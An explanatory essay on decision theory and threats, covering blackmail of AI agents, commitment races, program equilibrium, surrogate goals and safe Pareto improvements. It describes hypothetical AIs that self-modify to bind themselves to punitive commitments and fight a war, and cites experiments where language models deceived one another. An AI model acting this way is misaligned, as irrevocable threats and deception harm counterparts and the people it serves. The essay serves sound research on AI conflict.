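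The tickle defense can still work against a fallible sender if the owner can work out her forecast. Suppose she relies on records of who has paid before, and he can tell from his own record that she expected him to pay. The letter then already shows that his house is sound, so refusing is no longer bad news. To get her money, she has to predict him in a way that leaves his choice as his best evidence about her forecast. If the victim is a program, she could do this by running a copy of it, provided the program finds out what it will choose only by choosing.

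An EDT agent can also protect itself by committing early. Before any letter comes, the homeowner expects to be $990 better off with a policy of refusing than with a policy of paying, so he would spend up to $990 to bind himself to refuse. But he has to foresee the scheme and have a way to bind himself that the sender takes into account.

Some philosophers deny that EDT gives bad advice. According to Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory*, Arif Ahmed and Huw Price have argued convincingly that medical cases like the smoking lesion would have to be highly unusual for EDT to give the wrong answer. Their argument is less reassuring when someone can make money by constructing an unusual case, as the letter writer does.

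EDT agents can also lose money without a predictor, in variants of the Sleeping Beauty problem. In the standard version, an experimenter wakes Beauty once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and she cannot remember the first waking during the second. "Halfers" think she should give heads a probability of 1/2 on waking, and "thirders" say 1/3. Christopher Hitchcock's Dutch book against halfers includes a bet, offered at each waking, that costs 10 and pays 20 if the coin landed heads. An EDT halfer turns this bet down because she reasons that if she accepts, she will buy it twice after tails and lose 20, but only once after heads and gain 10. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) defends halfers along these lines and argues that CDT is not suitable for the problem.

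However, *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (Conitzer, 2015) gives a variant in which EDT fails for halfers and thirders alike. Beauty wakes on both days. One coin makes Monday's room white or black, and another makes Tuesday's room grey or the opposite color to Monday's. Before the experiment, a bookmaker sells her a bet that costs 20 and pays 42 if Tuesday's room is grey. In every white or black room, he offers a bet that costs 24 and pays 33 if Tuesday's room is the opposite color. If Tuesday's room is grey, she buys one of each and pays 44 to receive 42. If it is the opposite color, she buys the later bet twice and pays 68 in total to receive 66. She loses 2 either way. She accepts the first bet because its expected payout is 21. When she wakes in a white room, she thinks the chance of "opposite" is 2/3, and she takes buying now as evidence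 that she also buys in a black room, so she expects to gain (2/3) × 18 − (1/3) × 24 = 4. A CDT agent counts only the present bet, values it at (2/3) × 33 = 22, and declines to pay 24.

The bookmaker needs Beauty to forget, but doesn't need to know anything she doesn't. Such forgetting would be a strange condition to impose on a person, but it is easy to impose on software that someone can restart from a saved state. Conitzer (2017), in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, warns against using such games to settle what Beauty should believe, because odd choices in them can have causes other than her beliefs.

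### Threatening only those who will pay

In XOR blackmail, paying achieves nothing. In ordinary blackmail, it prevents the harm, which makes refusal much harder to justify.

Soares and Fallenstein give an example with the same AI trader. A researcher who has its source code has written a computer virus that would crash the market and cost her and the trader at least $150 million each. Once she releases the virus, it will activate unless the trader pays $100 million within a day. She is very risk-averse, so she releases it only if she is quite sure that the trader will pay.

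Once the virus is out, a CDT trader pays, because paying causes it to lose $100 million rather than $150 million. An EDT trader also pays, since losing $100 million is better news than losing $150 million. The researcher can predict this, so she releases the virus.

An FDT trader instead compares the policies of paying and refusing. If the researcher predicts perfectly, she threatens only traders that would pay, so a policy of paying costs $100 million and a policy of refusing costs nothing. The FDT trader therefore refuses, and the researcher has no reason to release the virus because she would lose $150 million herself.

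A CDT trader that foresaw the danger could commit itself to refusing, but only if it did so before the researcher copied its source code. A footnote to the MIRI exchange describes a variant in which the trader can rewrite itself after she has made the copy and before she decides whether to release the virus. She bases her prediction on the old code and takes into account that the trader can rewrite itself. The trader reasons that rewriting itself now cannot affect the copy, so it leaves itself unchanged and pays.

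Refusal protects the trader because the researcher loses money when a threat fails. With these figures, she gains $100 million if the trader pays and loses $150 million if it doesn't, so she needs more than a 60% chance of payment to profit on average. Suppose she predicts both payers and refusers with 95% accuracy. If half of all traders would pay, 95% of those she expects to pay will do so, and threatening them is very profitable. If only one trader in 20 would pay, just half of those she expects to pay will do so, and she loses an average of $25 million per threat. When enough traders would refuse, the remaining payers are therefore protected too.

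This protection disappears if she loses nothing when a threat fails, or if she has committed in advance to threatening everyone. A trader's policy then doesn't affect whether it is threatened, and refusing costs it an extra $50 million.

### The refuser who gets the threat anyway

Real predictors make mistakes, so some agents who would refuse to pay will still be threatened. Schwarz's main objection to functional decision theory (FDT), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, uses such a case. In his example, you have done something that would ruin you if it became public, and a blackmailer will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. She is extremely good at predicting people but not infallible. You are certain that you will never be in a similar situation again, so refusing cannot discourage future blackmailers. Schwarz thinks it would be insane not to pay. An FDT agent refuses because agents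 who refuse are less likely to get such threats, but Schwarz objects that this agent has already been blackmailed and can no longer avoid it.

The objection applies even to an agent that knows all the facts, including that its policy has already failed to prevent the threat. Such an agent can still choose ruin over losing a dollar.

How often FDT leads to this outcome depends on the error rate. Suppose a blackmailer demands $1,000, threatens $1,000,000 in harm, and is wrong about one in 2,000 payers and one in 2,000 refusers. Of 10,000 refusers, five are threatened by mistake and lose $1,000,000 each, an average of $500 per refuser. Of 10,000 payers, 9,995 are threatened and pay, an average loss of $999.50 per payer. Refusing therefore cuts the average loss by about half. But each of the five threatened refusers could have saved $999,000 by paying, and Schwarz asks what people in their position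 should do.

If she is wrong about one person in 500 instead, refusers lose an average of $2,000 and payers lose $998. Paying is then the better policy, so an FDT agent pays. In general, if she is wrong with probability *e*, refusers lose an average of *e* × harm and payers lose (1 − *e*) × demand. Refusing is better only when *e* is less than demand / (demand + harm).

| Demand | Threatened harm | An FDT agent refuses if the error rate is below |
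|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $150 million | 40% |
| $1,000 | $1,000,000 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| $1 | $1,000,000 | about 1 in 1,000,000 |

Schwarz doesn't give ruin a dollar value in his example. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, an FDT agent would refuse to pay the dollar only if the blackmailer was wrong less than about once in a million cases. His example therefore needs a more accurate blackmailer than it may seem to, since even an extremely reliable predictor could be wrong more often than that. But if the blackmailer is accurate enough, an FDT agent does refuse to pay, which Schwarz finds insane.

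A blackmailer can also exploit the threshold. If FDT agents believe that she is wrong 1% of the time, they will pay up to about $10,100 to avoid $1,000,000 in harm. She might therefore want a reputation for occasionally threatening refusers by mistake. She must be prepared to carry out those threats, but she may never have to if she keeps her demands low enough that everyone pays.

Supporters of FDT point out that agents who follow it do better on average when predictors are accurate. Schwarz largely grants this for purely selfish agents, but he doesn't accept average performance as the right test. He would compare how agents do across a wide range of decision problems, regardless of how they got into them. On that test, an agent that has already received a threat does better by following CDT. He adds that even someone designing an agent for lifetime success would have to consider its surroundings,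 because an opponent could set out to punish FDT agents.

Another reply, which Soares makes in the MIRI exchange, is that a predictor has to imagine the agent in situations that may never occur, and what the agent would do in them decides how the predictor treats it in reality. A commenter on Schwarz's post quotes a similar argument from the forum LessWrong, that a person facing blackmail might be a hypothetical version of the victim whom the blackmailer is considering. Schwarz answers that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him merely hypothetical. The argument gives someone who is certain of this no reason to refuse to pay.

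Schwarz also describes a case in which following FDT seems to make life worse. A man knows that having children would make him miserable. He has reason to believe his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably never have been born, and he would rather be miserable than not exist. Following FDT, he therefore has children, although his decision cannot affect his own birth. One commenter objects that the case is inconsistent if every father's choice must match his son's, since none of them would have had a reason to start the family. Schwarz replies that the match need not be perfect, and that he sees no meaningful statistical sense in which FDT agents do better here.

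Schwarz also worries that an FDT agent has to imagine something mathematically impossible when it considers paying, because it supposes that its decision function gives an answer the function does not in fact give. If the agent accepted whatever follows from that assumption, as mathematicians do in a proof by contradiction, it could conclude that paying would lead to anything at all. He also asks whether supposing a different answer in one problem leaves the answers to other problems unchanged. A blackmailer could exploit confusion about this, for example by varying her demand until the agent no longer connected it with those it had resolved to refuse.

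Schwarz suggests protecting agents by changing what they want rather than their decision theory. An agent with enough pride would rather suffer the harm than give in, so it refuses even under CDT, and a blackmailer who knows this won't threaten it. (Another proposal changes an agent's goals so that threats target something harmless.) Pride would protect the AI trader only if it valued not giving in at more than $50 million, the difference between the harm and the demand. If it valued this at $60 million, a blackmailer could threaten $170 million in harm instead of $150 million, and a CDT trader would pay the $100 million. An FDT trader would still refuse if it thought the blackmailer predicted well enough.

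## Threats and demands backed by a prior commitment

A commitment threat is a threat or demand whose maker has bound itself in advance to carry it out if the other side refuses. A blackmailer who relies on a forecast threatens only the people she expects to pay, so a known refuser can usually expect her to leave him alone. An opponent who has already bound himself doesn't need a forecast, only a victim who sees that he cannot back down and then chooses the best option left.

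### Chicken

In the game of Chicken, two drivers race toward each other, and each must swerve or go straight. A driver who swerves alone loses face, and if neither swerves they crash. The table gives the first driver's payoff, then the second's.

| | Second driver swerves | Second driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| First driver swerves | 0, 0 | −10, 10 |
| First driver goes straight | 10, −10 | −100, −100 |

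Each driver wants to do the opposite of what the other does. If he thinks the other will go straight with probability *r*, swerving is worth −10*r* to him and going straight is worth 10 × (1 − *r*) − 100*r*. Going straight is better only if *r* is below 10%.

Now suppose the first driver pulls off his steering wheel and throws it out of the window while the second is watching. The second driver must either swerve and lose 10 or go straight and lose 100. He swerves under CDT because nothing he does will bring the wheel back, and under EDT because swerving is better news once he has seen the wheel go. The first driver wins 10 by giving up the option to swerve. The economist Thomas Schelling showed that limiting one's own options can help, but *Conditional Recall* (2025) notes that it helps only if the other side believes the limit is real.

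The trick exploits the second driver's good sense. Against someone who would go straight whatever he saw, throwing out the wheel would be fatal.

### A game in which the better predictor loses

A demand can work in the same way without a visible act of commitment if the victim is good at prediction. Vladimir Slepnev described such a game in 2011, and Soares and Fallenstein use it to show a weakness in updateless decision theory. A human and an AI agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number they wrote, in dollars. Otherwise, both get nothing.

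The agent can simulate the human completely. The human doesn't know how the agent works, but he has heard that it is a very powerful predictor. He reasons that it will foresee whatever he writes and adapt to it, so he writes 9. The agent foresees the 9 and considers its options:

- If it writes 0, it gets nothing.
- If it writes 1, it gets $1.
- If it writes 2 or more, the total exceeds 10 and it gets nothing.

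It writes 1, and the human collects $9.

If the agent had been unable to predict the human, it might well have written 5, and a human who expected that would have done best to write 5 too. Prediction hurts the agent because it makes the agent's choice a response to the human's. The human cannot simulate the agent, so his number does not depend on the agent's specific plans. Soares and Fallenstein compare his position to a first-mover advantage and find it unsatisfactory that greater predictive power can harm an agent.

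The forecast doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose the agent thinks the human has written 9 with probability *c* and 5 otherwise. Writing 1 earns the agent $1 either way, while writing 5 earns it an average of (1 − *c*) × $5, so it gives in whenever *c* is above 80%. The human can also be unsure whether the agent will give in. If writing 5 would guarantee him $5, writing 9 is better for him on average as long as the agent gives in with probability above 5/9.

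*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for companies whose AI agents deal with other companies' agents, warns that an agent may find a flaw in its counterpart and build a strategy around it. It says this is most likely when the exploiting agent is more capable, because it is then better able to spot the flaw. In Slepnev's game, however, the less capable player exploits the more capable one, and he needs to know only one thing about his opponent to do so.

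The agent could instead have a policy of writing 5 against anyone who writes 9. Both players would get nothing if the human wrote 9, but a human who had studied the agent would foresee this and write 5. The policy does not help against a human who acts on a rumor about powerful predictors, because he will write 9 whatever the agent's policy is. To choose well, a policy-selecting agent must know whether its opponent's choice depends on its own policy.

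### The race to commit first

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, considers what happens when both sides see the advantage of committing first. He focuses on consequentialists, his term for agents that choose entirely by expected consequences, regardless of how their options came about. He says they are both bullies and cowards, because they will threaten anyone they expect to give in without retaliating, and they will give in to a credible threat if refusing would be worse for them, even though the other side deliberately made it so.

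Concern for reputation usually keeps a consequentialist agent from giving in to threats. Such an agent will not hand its lunch money to a schoolyard bully, for example, if doing so would invite much more bullying later. But it may give in when a single encounter matters more than all the later ones, or when nobody else will hear about it.

Each consequentialist wants to commit before the other does. The order depends on how much each agent has learned about the other's commitments when it makes its own, not on clock time. An agent that learns of a tough demand will adapt to it, as the predictor did in Slepnev's game. An agent that commits before it has learned or worked out the other's demand cannot be swayed this way. Consequentialists would do better as a group if they all learned more before committing, but each has a reason to commit while still ignorant.

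Suppose each driver in a game of Chicken thinks there is a 5% chance that the other has already thrown out his steering wheel, and thinks that a driver who keeps his wheel will swerve if he has to. A driver who throws out his wheel without looking expects 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5. A driver who looks first and responds sensibly expects 0.95 × 0 − 0.05 × 10 = −0.5. So both drivers throw out their wheels, and each loses 100. Each made the better choice given his beliefs, but those beliefs were wrong because the other driver was reasoning in the same way.

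The two sides can end in disaster even if neither is greedy. Kokotajlo imagines two advanced AIs that think about game theory for a while, then modify themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. Their ideas of what counts as bullying differ slightly because they rely on different standard theories of fair bargaining. The Nash solution is the deal that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained.

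Suppose the AIs have 100 units of a resource to share, and the second can use at most 60. The Nash solution maximizes the product of their shares, so each gets 50. Kalai–Smorodinsky gives each AI the same fraction of the most it could hope for, which is 100 units for the first and 60 for the second. That fraction is 62.5%, so the first gets 62.5 units and the second 37.5. If the first insists on 62.5 and the second on 50, their demands total 112.5 units, more than the 100 available. Each regards the other as a bully and has bound itself to fight bullies. In Kokotajlo's story, the AIs meet many years later and end up in an all-out war.

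Kokotajlo argues that even an intelligent AI might make such a foolish commitment, because the pressure to commit comes early, when it may not yet be wise enough to see the mistake. He also gives three reasons why AIs might carry out ruinous threats even if people rarely do: an AI may be able to bind itself simply by changing its code, it could prove its commitments more easily than a person can, and its victims may find it harder to retaliate. To illustrate the danger, he describes a friend who, as a toddler, used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and he asks readers to imagine how badly this would have gone if she had been able to commit to it. He is not certain that commitment races will be a big problem, and he described his claims as strong but "weakly held".

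### Choosing a policy in advance

A policy of never swerving protects an agent from drivers who predict that policy before deciding whether to throw out their steering wheels, just as a policy of refusing blackmail protects it from blackmailers who predict the refusal. A driver who predicts the agent's policy keeps his wheel and swerves, so the agent gains 10. But a driver who throws out his wheel without predicting the agent's policy crashes into the agent.

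Suppose that a fraction *s* of the drivers an agent expects to meet predict its policy before deciding whether to throw out their steering wheels, and the rest throw them out regardless. Never swerving scores an average of 10*s* − 100 × (1 − *s*), while always giving in scores −10. Never swerving is better only if *s* is above about 82%. Under policy selection, the best response to commitment threats therefore depends on what the agent believes about its opponents before it meets them.

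*Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (Soto, 2024) argues that updateless agents face an unavoidable trade-off. An updateless agent must decide in advance, for each piece of information it might receive, whether to let that information affect its later actions. Using the information lets the agent respond well to what others have done, but also lets others exploit its response. Ignoring the information prevents others from exploiting the agent in this way, but may lead it into a conflict it could have avoided. Soto sees no rule for making this choice that works whatever the agent believes. Two updateless agents with different starting beliefs may adopt incompatible policies and end up in a conflict that both wanted to avoid.

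A commenter on Soto's post illustrates the problem with the game of Chicken and a program called HawkBot, which always goes straight. If you would swerve for HawkBot, your opponent has a reason to become HawkBot. If you wouldn't, you are basically HawkBot too, and you will crash when you play against another one.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote the paper on functional decision theory, objected that an updateless agent never needs to stay ignorant, because it can learn anything and then react as its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agrees that the agent can learn freely, but his concern is whether its actions should depend on what it learns. The agent has to decide this using beliefs it formed before it knew much about the other side.

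Another commenter suggests a compromise in which the agent takes into account everything it learns by reasoning but keeps to its original policy when it observes something new. The agent then never has a reason to avoid thinking, which removes much of the pressure to commit hastily. Soto doubts that every other agent would accept the same limit, since one that didn't could take advantage of those that did. He also points out that philosophers have long questioned whether learning by reasoning can be sharply distinguished from learning by observation.

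### Making a commitment conditional

Agents may be able to avoid blind commitments by making each commitment depend on what the other side commits to. In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz developed a version of this called program equilibrium, in which each player submits a program that can read the other's source code.

In one version of the prisoner's dilemma, two players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. A player can submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both submit this program, both get 2. A player who submits anything else against it gets at most 1, because it will defect. Requiring an exact match is fragile, since a stray space in the code could ruin it, but researchers have designed programs that instead look for a proof that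 the other will cooperate.

An agent does not need an unusual decision theory to use these conditional programs, as Anthony DiGiovanni, who researches conflict between AI systems, pointed out in a 2023 reply to common claims about game theory. When one program reads another's code, that code causes the first program's response, so a CDT agent has good reason to submit a conditional program if it can.

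However, DiGiovanni distinguishes problems in which both sides want the same joint outcome from those in which they disagree about which deal to make. Conditional commitments work well in a prisoner's dilemma because both players prefer joint cooperation to joint defection and only need assurance that the other will do its part. In Chicken, each driver wants the other to swerve. Similarly, the two AIs with 100 units could read each other's code perfectly and find that one will share only if it gets 62.5 units, and the other only if it gets 50.

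### Refusing with a chosen probability

Yudkowsky has proposed a way to resist unfair demands without always ending in conflict. It is easiest to explain with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide $10 and a second player accepts or refuses. If the second player refuses, both get nothing.

Suppose the responder thinks $5 each is fair, and the proposer demands $6. If the responder always accepts such demands, the proposer gains by making them. If he always refuses, both get nothing, even when the proposer sincerely thinks $6 is fair. Yudkowsky suggests that the responder accept with a probability slightly below 5/6, so that the proposer averages slightly less than the $5 she could have had by asking for an even split.

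If the responder accepts 80% of the time, for example, the proposer averages 0.8 × $6 = $4.80, and he averages 0.8 × $4 = $3.20. He gives up $0.80 compared with always accepting, but she no longer has a reason to demand more than $5. He has to refuse larger demands more often. If she asks for $9, he has to accept less than 5/9 of the time, which leaves him about $0.55 on average.

The same method works in Chicken, but the driver who uses it loses more. A driver who has thrown out his steering wheel gains 10 if the other driver swerves and loses 100 if they crash. If the other driver goes straight 10% of the time, the committed driver averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −1, which is worse than the 0 he could have had by keeping his wheel. The driver who resists loses 10 when he swerves and 100 when they crash, so he averages −0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 100 = −19, compared with −10 if he always swerved.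 Resisting is worthwhile only if it deters enough people from throwing out their wheels.

The method also requires the agent to tell a threat from bad luck. A driver would swerve for a boulder in the road, because his willingness to swerve does not make boulders more likely to roll into it. A comment on Mikhail Samin's post *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* applies this to opponents who behave like boulders. By default, an FDT agent swerves for them unless doing so would cause it to meet more of them. An attacker therefore has a reason to pose as an obstacle that the agent would have met whether or not it swerves.

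If the two sides sincerely disagree about fairness, they can try a method from Yudkowsky's *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*. Suppose an agent thinks a fair deal would give each side 100, but would also accept some worse deals, such as 98 for itself and 99 for the other side, or 96 and 98. It lists these deals, the other agent makes a similar list based on its own idea of fairness, and they settle on a deal that appears on both lists. Every concession also reduces what the other side gets, so neither agent gains by pretending to have a more demanding idea of fairness. *Cooperative Oracles* generalizes the method by giving each player a "fair set" of outcomes in which it does not feel exploited.

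DiGiovanni accepts that this procedure works once both sides have agreed to use it, but doubts that they always would. An aggressive AI may be confident that its opponent will back down even without the procedure. If it takes part, the opponent knows that the worst conflict is ruled out and may demand more, so the aggressive AI may prefer to stay out. The opponent could promise not to raise its demands, but it would then have to prove how it would have behaved if the aggressive AI had stayed out, which may be hard.

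He is also unconvinced by the simpler advice to demand a fair share and punish those who demand more. This solves the whole problem only if nearly all capable agents follow it and agree on what is fair, or if the other side adapts to whatever policy the agent chooses. But the other side may refuse to adapt for fear of exploitation, just as the agent does.

### Whether a superintelligence would solve the problem

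Yudkowsky thinks commitment races occur only between agents that act, in some sense, like idiots when they meet a committed opponent. A sane agent would refuse unfair demands often enough to make them unprofitable, so nobody would gain by racing to commit.

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by another route. The post considers two distant artificial superintelligences (ASIs) that influence each other only by simulating each other. Each can avoid being swayed by the other's threats by choosing its own commitment before it runs the simulation. It has plenty of time to think, because nothing forces it to run the simulation before it is ready.

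Both sides must still make compatible demands without seeing each other's, and the post proposes penalties to keep small errors from turning into disasters. Suppose two agents are dividing a pie. If each asks for 49%, there is no conflict. If each asks for 51%, each destroys whatever the other holds above 49%, plus half a percentage point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. Each loss increases the penalty that the losing side imposes in return, until both sides have 47%. Each is then 4 points short of 51%, so its penalty is 2 points, which puts the other side 2 points below 49%.

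The extra penalty is meant to deter greedy demands. If each agent only cut the other's share to 49%, an agent would lose nothing by asking for 70%. It would get 70% if its partner had asked for just 30%, and 49% otherwise.

A few days after publishing the post, its author reported a possibly fatal flaw. An agent might add an exception to its commitment and give in to any opponent that had bound itself irrevocably before realizing the agent would do so. The exception seems to have no downside, since it spares the agent a damaging fight and cannot encourage anyone who did not know about it. But if agents make this exception, an opponent that binds itself without knowing about it still wins, and the race may start again. The author still thinks the penalties could stop a small overlap between demands from escalating.

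Soto questions the more general argument that a superintelligence could solve this problem because it can solve many other hard ones. As a system becomes more capable, it gets better at beating a human at Go but not at beating a copy of itself, and he thinks bargaining is more like playing the copy. More capable agents will find better ways to cooperate, but also better ways to get a slightly larger share.

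DiGiovanni argues that superintelligences could fight even though fighting is wasteful, because a risk can look worthwhile beforehand and still end badly, as it did for the two drivers who each put the danger at 5%. He still expects that smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict, since more opponents will accept fair demands, which makes those demands safer. His objection is to how confidently others argue that superintelligences would not fight, and it seems reasonable. The proposed solutions work when agents share an idea of fairness, or at least a procedure for handling their differences, and no one has shown that independently built agents would arrive at either.

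### What an attacker has to prove

*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) asks how the United States could assure its rivals that it would not abuse a decisive lead in AI. It defines a credible commitment as one that adversaries believe will hold, and distinguishes costly signals from measures that make the forbidden act difficult or impossible. Threats can be backed in either way. A driver who throws out his steering wheel makes it impossible for himself to swerve. A driver who keeps his wheel could deposit money that he will lose if he swerves. If the other driver refuses to swerve, crashing leaves the first 90 worse off than swerving, so a deposit worth less than 90 would not convince anyone who knew his payoffs.

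An attacker may need very little credibility against a victim who only compares expected losses. In the Chicken table, such a victim would swerve if it saw a more than 10% chance that the other car would go straight. The AI trader, facing a demand for $100 million and a threatened loss of $150 million, would give in if it saw a more than two-thirds chance that the threat would be carried out. If the demand is $1 and the threatened harm is $1,000,000, any chance above one in a million is enough. An agent like this would hand over small sums to almost anyone who could describe a large enough disaster, including people who were bluffing.

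These figures assume that giving in is certain to prevent the harm, and the attacker has to prove that too. The value of giving in depends on how much it reduces the chance of harm. If the trader thinks there is a 90% chance of a crash after refusing and a 30% chance after paying, payment saves it an average of 0.6 × $150 million = $90 million, which is less than the demand. An attacker known for being ruthless but not for keeping his word would therefore fail here.

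A policy-selecting victim is harder to convince. The attacker has to show that he would have made the same commitment whatever the victim's policy was. Otherwise, the victim will refuse the demand in order to discourage such commitments. A commenter on the 2025 post about superintelligence explains why this is difficult. An unfair negotiator might make itself as unresponsive as a rock and hide its origin. But if many negotiators do this, other agents will come to suspect all rocks and refuse their unfair terms.

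Software attackers can prove a commitment in a way people cannot, because one program can show another its source code. *Conditional Recall* points out that this fails if the other side cannot inspect all the code or if someone can change it after the inspection. The victim also has to know that the code it has read controls whatever would do the harm, and that the attacker's owner cannot cancel the threat. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) reviews the use of cryptography for such commitments and notes that it creates new security risks. The paper also cites experiments in which language models that could read each other's programs showed both cooperation and deception.

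Without such proof, a threat from an AI agent is what game theorists call cheap talk, a statement that the speaker loses nothing by making and isn't bound to honor. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) argues that this is a particular problem for AI agents because people can start and end them at will, so they may have no stable reputation to lose. Today's agents also give others some reason to doubt their commitments. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) examines negotiations between AI agents and counts it as a distinct type of failure when an agent publicly commits to an action and then does something else without warning. *Empty Commitments* (2026) is about agents that promise users things they cannot deliver.

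Even a credible commitment fails if the victim does not learn of it in time or has already bound itself to refuse. The attacker then has to carry out a threat that may hurt him as much as it hurts the victim. The human in Slepnev's game takes the same risk when he writes 9. If the rumor is false and the agent cannot predict him, the agent may write 5, and both will get nothing.

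## Surrogate goals, which redirect threats to something harmless

A surrogate goal is an extra goal that an owner gives an AI agent to redirect threats. It makes the agent want to prevent an event that is harmless to the owner exactly as much as it wants to prevent the real harm. The owner hopes that attackers will then threaten the harmless event instead, so that the owner is unharmed even if they carry out the threat. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016 while at the Center, and Tobias Baumann coined the name in 2017.

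In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann imagines a woman who makes herself care strongly about preventing anyone from creating a platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across. An extortionist who would have threatened to kill her now threatens to make the sphere unless she pays him. She may still pay, because she dreads the sphere. But if she refuses and he carries out his threat, she survives.

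### The same threat with and without a surrogate goal

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives a more ordinary example. Bob lets an AI agent make decisions for his business, and a competitor, Alice, threatens to spend $100 on negative ads about him. Bob can tell his agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 of her own money as about her spending it on the ads.

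Suppose Alice demands $400, the ads would cost Bob $1,000, and his agent gives in to such threats 60% of the time. Alice always carries out her threat if the agent refuses.

| | Alice threatens to run ads | Alice threatens to burn $100 |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's average gain | 0.6 × $400 − 0.4 × $100 = $200 | 0.6 × $400 − 0.4 × $100 = $200 |
| Bob's loss if the agent pays | $400 | $400 |
| Bob's loss if the agent refuses | $1,000 | $0 |
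| Bob's average loss | $640 | $240 |

Alice does equally well either way, so her incentives are unchanged. But this works only if the agent gives in to both threats equally often. If it always refused when she threatened to burn money, she would go back to threatening ads. A CDT agent that kept its old goals would refuse, since it has no reason to pay $400 to stop Alice from burning her own money. Bob therefore has to change what the agent wants before the threat arrives. A policy-selecting agent may not need new goals, because, as Baumann points out, an updateless agent can treat threats against the harmless target as serious if that is the best policy for its original goals.

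A surrogate goal limits the damage from threats without settling which decision theory is right, because it leaves open how often the agent should give in. An agent that always gives in gains nothing from a surrogate goal, since nobody has to carry out a threat against it, but an agent that refuses benefits. In Schwarz's objection to FDT, for example, a blackmailer mistakenly threatens an agent that refuses to give in. That agent would not face ruin if the blackmailer threatened a surrogate goal instead.

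### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are a special case of safe Pareto improvements, which Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) define in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*. Economists call a change a Pareto improvement if it makes someone better off and nobody worse off. The safe version is stricter and applies to players who leave a game to representatives, such as AI agents. New instructions to the representatives are a safe Pareto improvement if every player is certain to do at least as well as under the original instructions. The players don't need to estimate how their representatives would have played.

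In their main example, two countries want the same oil-rich desert, and each appoints a commission to decide whether to demand it. A country with an army can invade one without, so by default both raise armies, and if both demand the desert, they fight a war. The countries could instead tell their commissions to raise no army and, if both demand the desert, to treat that outcome as if it were a war. The table gives the first country's payoff, then the second's.

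| | With armies | Without armies, as the commissions score it | Without armies, as the countries experience it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand the desert | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only the first demands it | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only the second demands it | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither demands it | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Oesterheld and Conitzer make two assumptions about the commissions. First, the commissions never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and deleting such options doesn't affect how they play. Second, they play games with the same structure in the same way. Under these assumptions, the commissions make the same demands with or without armies, and the only difference is that a war becomes a harmless clash. For example, if each commission demands the desert a quarter of the time, they clash one time in 16. Changing each country's payoff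 from a clash from −3 to 1 then raises its average payoff from 0.75 to 1.

Both countries must be willing to give the new instructions. A country that disarmed alone would lose 5 to an armed rival, so each makes its instructions conditional on the other giving matching ones. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that neither side can then gain by unilaterally changing its instructions, provided that each would have received at least as much in the original game as it could get if the other side tried to minimize its payoff.

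The two sides can also accept the change even if they disagree about what would have happened without it. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) contrasts this with an agreement in Chicken to choose at random who swerves. A driver who expects the other to swerve anyway would reject that agreement, and a driver who doesn't might pretend to expect it. A safe Pareto improvement replaces each possible outcome with one that is at least as good for both, so even a driver who is sure of winning loses nothing by accepting.

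Their results also help explain why the commissions need altered goals. Suppose the countries played a substitute game under their own goals, and could only promise to act in certain ways or burn money depending on its result. To keep the same structure, the substitute would have to rescale each country's payoffs by multiplying them all by a positive number and adding a constant. But neither country can do better than it does in (2, 0) or (0, 2) without the other doing worse, so those outcomes would have to stay the same. A rescaling that leaves two different payoffs unchanged leaves all of them unchanged, including the −3 for war.

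In another safe Pareto improvement, the two sides bargain as they otherwise would and replace the outcome only if bargaining breaks down. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), by DiGiovanni and colleagues, calls this renegotiation. Clifton's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2020) describes a simulated war that could replace a real one. Suppose two countries dispute a territory worth 100, a war would do 20 worth of damage to each, and both trust a simulation in which the first wins 70% of the time. Fighting has an expected value of 0.7 × 100 − 20 = 50 for the first country and 0.3 × 100 − 20 = 10 for the second. If they let one run of the simulation decide who gets the territory, the expected values rise to 70 and 30.

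However, making conflict less harmful may encourage a side to demand more. In its research agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that each side might therefore join only if the other's demands would have been the same had it stayed out. DiGiovanni and colleagues give conditions under which both sides would choose to take part. According to the agenda, these include being able to verify how the other side would have behaved in different circumstances. The conditions also include assumptions about how aggressively a side that stays out will bargain. It is unclear how often real AI systems would meet them.

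### Getting the threatener to switch targets

Only the victim has to change its agent to use a surrogate goal, but the threatener has to know about the change and believe it. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* explains why this is difficult. People often infer what an agent cares about from what it does. An agent that spends money to protect Bob's reputation evidently cares about his reputation, but a good surrogate goal should not affect the agent's behavior when nobody is making threats. To prove its concern, the agent could spend some money on preventing the harmless events, but this would be a waste for Bob.

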